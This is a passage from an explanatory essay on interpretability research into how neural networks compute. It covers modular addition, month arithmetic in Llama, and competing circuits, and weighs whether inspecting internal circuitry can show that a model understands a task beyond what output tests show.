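Nanda and colleagues found that the network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In perfect arithmetic, one value would be enough to identify the right answer, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

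Measurements and interventions support this account. A formula of this kind explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values calculated from sines and cosines, accuracy didn't change. Removing the five frequencies from the scores lowered accuracy to the level of guessing. Removing everything else reduced the error penalty by 70%, which would be hard to explain if the network were using some other procedure. Later research, such as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), treats the circle account as established and examines how training produces this procedure.

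### What the procedure says about untested sums

If a researcher had tested this network on only 1,000 of the sums it wasn't trained on, she could use the score to estimate its average accuracy on the rest, but she would learn very little about one particular sum, such as 97 + 58. Knowing the network's procedure would give her a reason to expect the right answer, 42, because the rules for adding angles hold for every pair of angles, and the network has angles for both 97 and 58. She would also have some reason to rule out a quus-like exception, because she would have found nothing in the procedure that would produce one.

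Her reason isn't a proof, because the 5% of variation that the formula leaves out could include an exception for a few pairs. The procedure also doesn't cover 200 + 5, because the network has no input for 200. Nanda and colleagues didn't need the inference, since they had tested every sum, but their network shows how such an inference would work in a case where anyone can check the conclusion.

Examining the internals also revealed learning that the test score didn't show. The network memorised its training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on the test sums hardly improved, but removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training sums. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. Its test accuracy rose sharply only later, as training removed the remaining memorised answers.

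A tester who stopped after 9,000 passes would have concluded from the score that the network could only memorise. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for because they had already analysed the finished network. Someone watching the training for the first time would have found it much harder to identify them.

### Months, weekdays and plain sums

The network in that experiment had only one task to learn. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a procedure shared across tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums.

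Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in a circle. Llama could therefore have worked out which month comes six months after August by moving six places round that circle. Feucht and colleagues found that it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February.

They showed this by moving activity from one prompt to another. When they put part of the layer 18 activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, activity from a question about months made the model complete an unrelated sum with the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September but produced different numbers, so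 the activity at this stage represented the total, not the month.

Most of the computation at layer 18 depends on 28 neurons (units of the network), about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The table shows how the model did on plain sums when the researchers switched neurons off.

| Neurons switched off in layer 18 | Accuracy on plain sums |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The 28 | 24% |
| All except the 28 | 86% |

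Sixteen of the 28 neurons mattered for months and fifteen for weekdays. Different groups of neurons calculate the total's position on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The circle of 2 only distinguishes odd from even, and switching off its two neurons made the model more likely to give an answer that was off by one.

The months example also shows how a probe can mislead. A probe can find the circle of months wherever the model processes the word "August". But at the position where the model works out the answer, the circle appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition at layer 18. A researcher who used only the probe might well have concluded that Llama adds months by moving around this circle.

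The internals also helped explain some wrong answers. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers moved internal activity from the questions it got wrong into its processing of plain sums, the model gave the right total for the original question, such as 30, 63% of the time. It had often added correctly but then failed to turn a total like 30 into June. A tester could have asked for 20 + 10 separately, but a correct answer wouldn't have shown that the model did that sum when the question was about October.

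Feucht and colleagues don't assume that other models work this way. They tested only questions that count forwards, and they haven't worked out how the model turns 14 into February. In one set of experiments, they had to strengthen the signal tenfold to change the answers, so other activity in the model probably affects the answers too.

Adding months as numbers needn't count against the model's grasp of months, since many people do the same. But a general procedure for adding doesn't guarantee correct answers about months. Llama correctly answered 82% of questions about months up to a year ahead, and most of its mistakes were on questions whose answer fell in the next calendar year.

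### The same answers from different procedures

Showing that one network uses a procedure doesn't show that another network with the same answers uses it too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do addition in which numbers wrap around to 0 at 59. A standard transformer learned to add angles, which they call the clock method. A simpler version that couldn't adjust how much weight it gave to each input learned a different method, which they call the pizza method.

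Both networks placed the numbers on circles, so a probe for circles would have found them in both. The pizza network then used the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 7 and 5 all add up to 12, and their halfway points lie on the line from 12 to 6. Every other total has its own line through the centre. The network found which line the halfway point was closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

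The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. A circle of 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers cause similar trouble. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%, and the clock network got 100%.

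Even when the two methods give the same answer, they score it differently. For one circle, the pizza method's score for an answer c is the clock method's score multiplied by

|cos(πk(a − b) / 59)|

which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the simpler network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A tester who recorded only the final answers might see no difference between the networks, but one who also recorded the scores could find it without looking at any hidden layer.

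Whether these procedures are different depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm covers the apparently different solutions.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, shows a starker contrast. It compares small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour at every position. Visitors to a website had bred one network over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and it drew a skull. The researchers trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were almost identical.

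Changing single weights in the first network opened the skull's mouth or made one of its eyes wink. Similar changes in the second mostly distorted the picture. A test that compared the two pictures would have missed this difference and given both networks practically full marks. The researchers call the second network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation" because it splits up related information and mixes unrelated information. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them worse at handling new cases and learning new things. That remains a hypothesis, since a network that draws one skull is very different from a language model.

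### Several routes in one model

A single model may also have more than one way to do a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for circuits that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Their program looked for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off. It then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

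The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each got every sentence right. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all those in either set. Across twenty searches, the program used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 of them appeared in every set.

A researcher who finds a sound circuit and later sees the model answer without it can't conclude that the answer came from a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann call that mistake the localisation fallacy. A related mistake is to conclude that a model lacks understanding because one part of its method is crude. For example, when a model adds 36 + 59, its rough estimate of the sum is crude, but it works well combined with the exact last digit.

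Chen and colleagues think their circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their results leave room for doubt, because the program chose the connections by how well they did the task with everything else switched off. Connections chosen this way may do the task on their own even if the intact model doesn't use them that way.

The circuits also seem to depend on some shared parts. With the first set of connections removed, the rest of the model got only 46% right, about what it would get by guessing between the two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections. Three connections were enough by themselves to get 86.7% right. Cutting any one of them in the full model hardly changed its accuracy, but cutting any two reduced it from 100% to about 31%.

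No single connection is indispensable, as Chen and colleagues say, but the full model relies heavily on a few of them together. They did find good circuits without any of the three connections when they searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear.

### Understanding as sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann conclude from such evidence that language models are "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some notes are expert and others careless, but the jury still delivers one verdict.

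Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that matches the relevant parts of the subject closely enough for the task. The case has to activate the circuitry, the model has to apply it correctly, and the circuitry has to control the output. The circuitry can consist of several parts that wouldn't be enough separately, and the model doesn't have to use the same circuitry every time. They use "depth" of understanding for the circuitry's accuracy and generality, and "hold" for how reliably it controls the output.

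The definition distinguishes failures that can look the same in a model's outputs. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but its routes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to make detours. They concluded that it hadn't learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague have since examined the network's internal activity and report that it does contain an accurate map. They say it makes mistakes on unfamiliar routes because it fails to track its position on that map. If they are right, its understanding has depth but a weak hold, and its developers should work on how it tracks its position.

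When language models made mistakes in balancing brackets, reliable mechanisms were active but unreliable ones overrode them. Researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, and accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100% in some cases. This is strong evidence that the models already had the ability, because the researchers only amplified mechanisms that were already there.

Good performance can also mislead. A version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in one kind of review or the other. Examining its internals showed that the names influenced the verdict before the model had fully processed the review. Replacing the name often reversed the verdict, which a tester could have found from outputs alone if she had thought to try it.

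### Can anyone check this without testing outputs?

A researcher probably cannot establish that a model has sound circuitry without also testing its outputs. By definition, circuitry is sound only if it would give sufficiently reliable answers across a range of cases when in control. For modular addition, she can check this mathematically because she knows the right answers and can write down the procedure. Diagnosing preeclampsia has no comparable formula, so she would need cases with diagnoses that doctors had confirmed.

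To find out whether a component controls the output, a researcher has to change the component and look at the output. Even naming a feature usually involves looking at the examples that activate it, which brings back the problem of the three-line haiku.

She also has to show that the model uses the circuitry reliably. Suppose she examines 100 cases and finds that sound circuitry determines the output in all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, she can be 95% confident only that it does so in at least 86% of cases from that source. Knowing how the mechanism works may give her reasons to expect a higher rate, but she still has to decide which new cases are similar enough to those she examined, as she would with a test score.

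Queloz and Beckmann accept that output tests can provide evidence of understanding when nobody can inspect the model, and they suggest checking whether it can explain, predict and correct mistakes in addition to doing the task. They think this evidence alone can't distinguish a shallow ability that the model uses reliably from a deep one that it uses unreliably. That is often true of a single score, but well-chosen tests can sometimes tell the two apart, for example when a reminder or more time to reason brings out an ability that had seemed to be missing.

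Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models, and nobody can fully trace the largest ones. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a developer may need to examine only how a model does one type of task. They expect developers to publish more of this evidence in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A doctor could then check whether anyone had examined how the model diagnoses complications of pregnancy. She couldn't learn from the card whether sound circuitry had controlled the answer about her own patient. Monitoring one known circuit might not be enough to find out either, because the model could have reached a good diagnosis through other circuitry.
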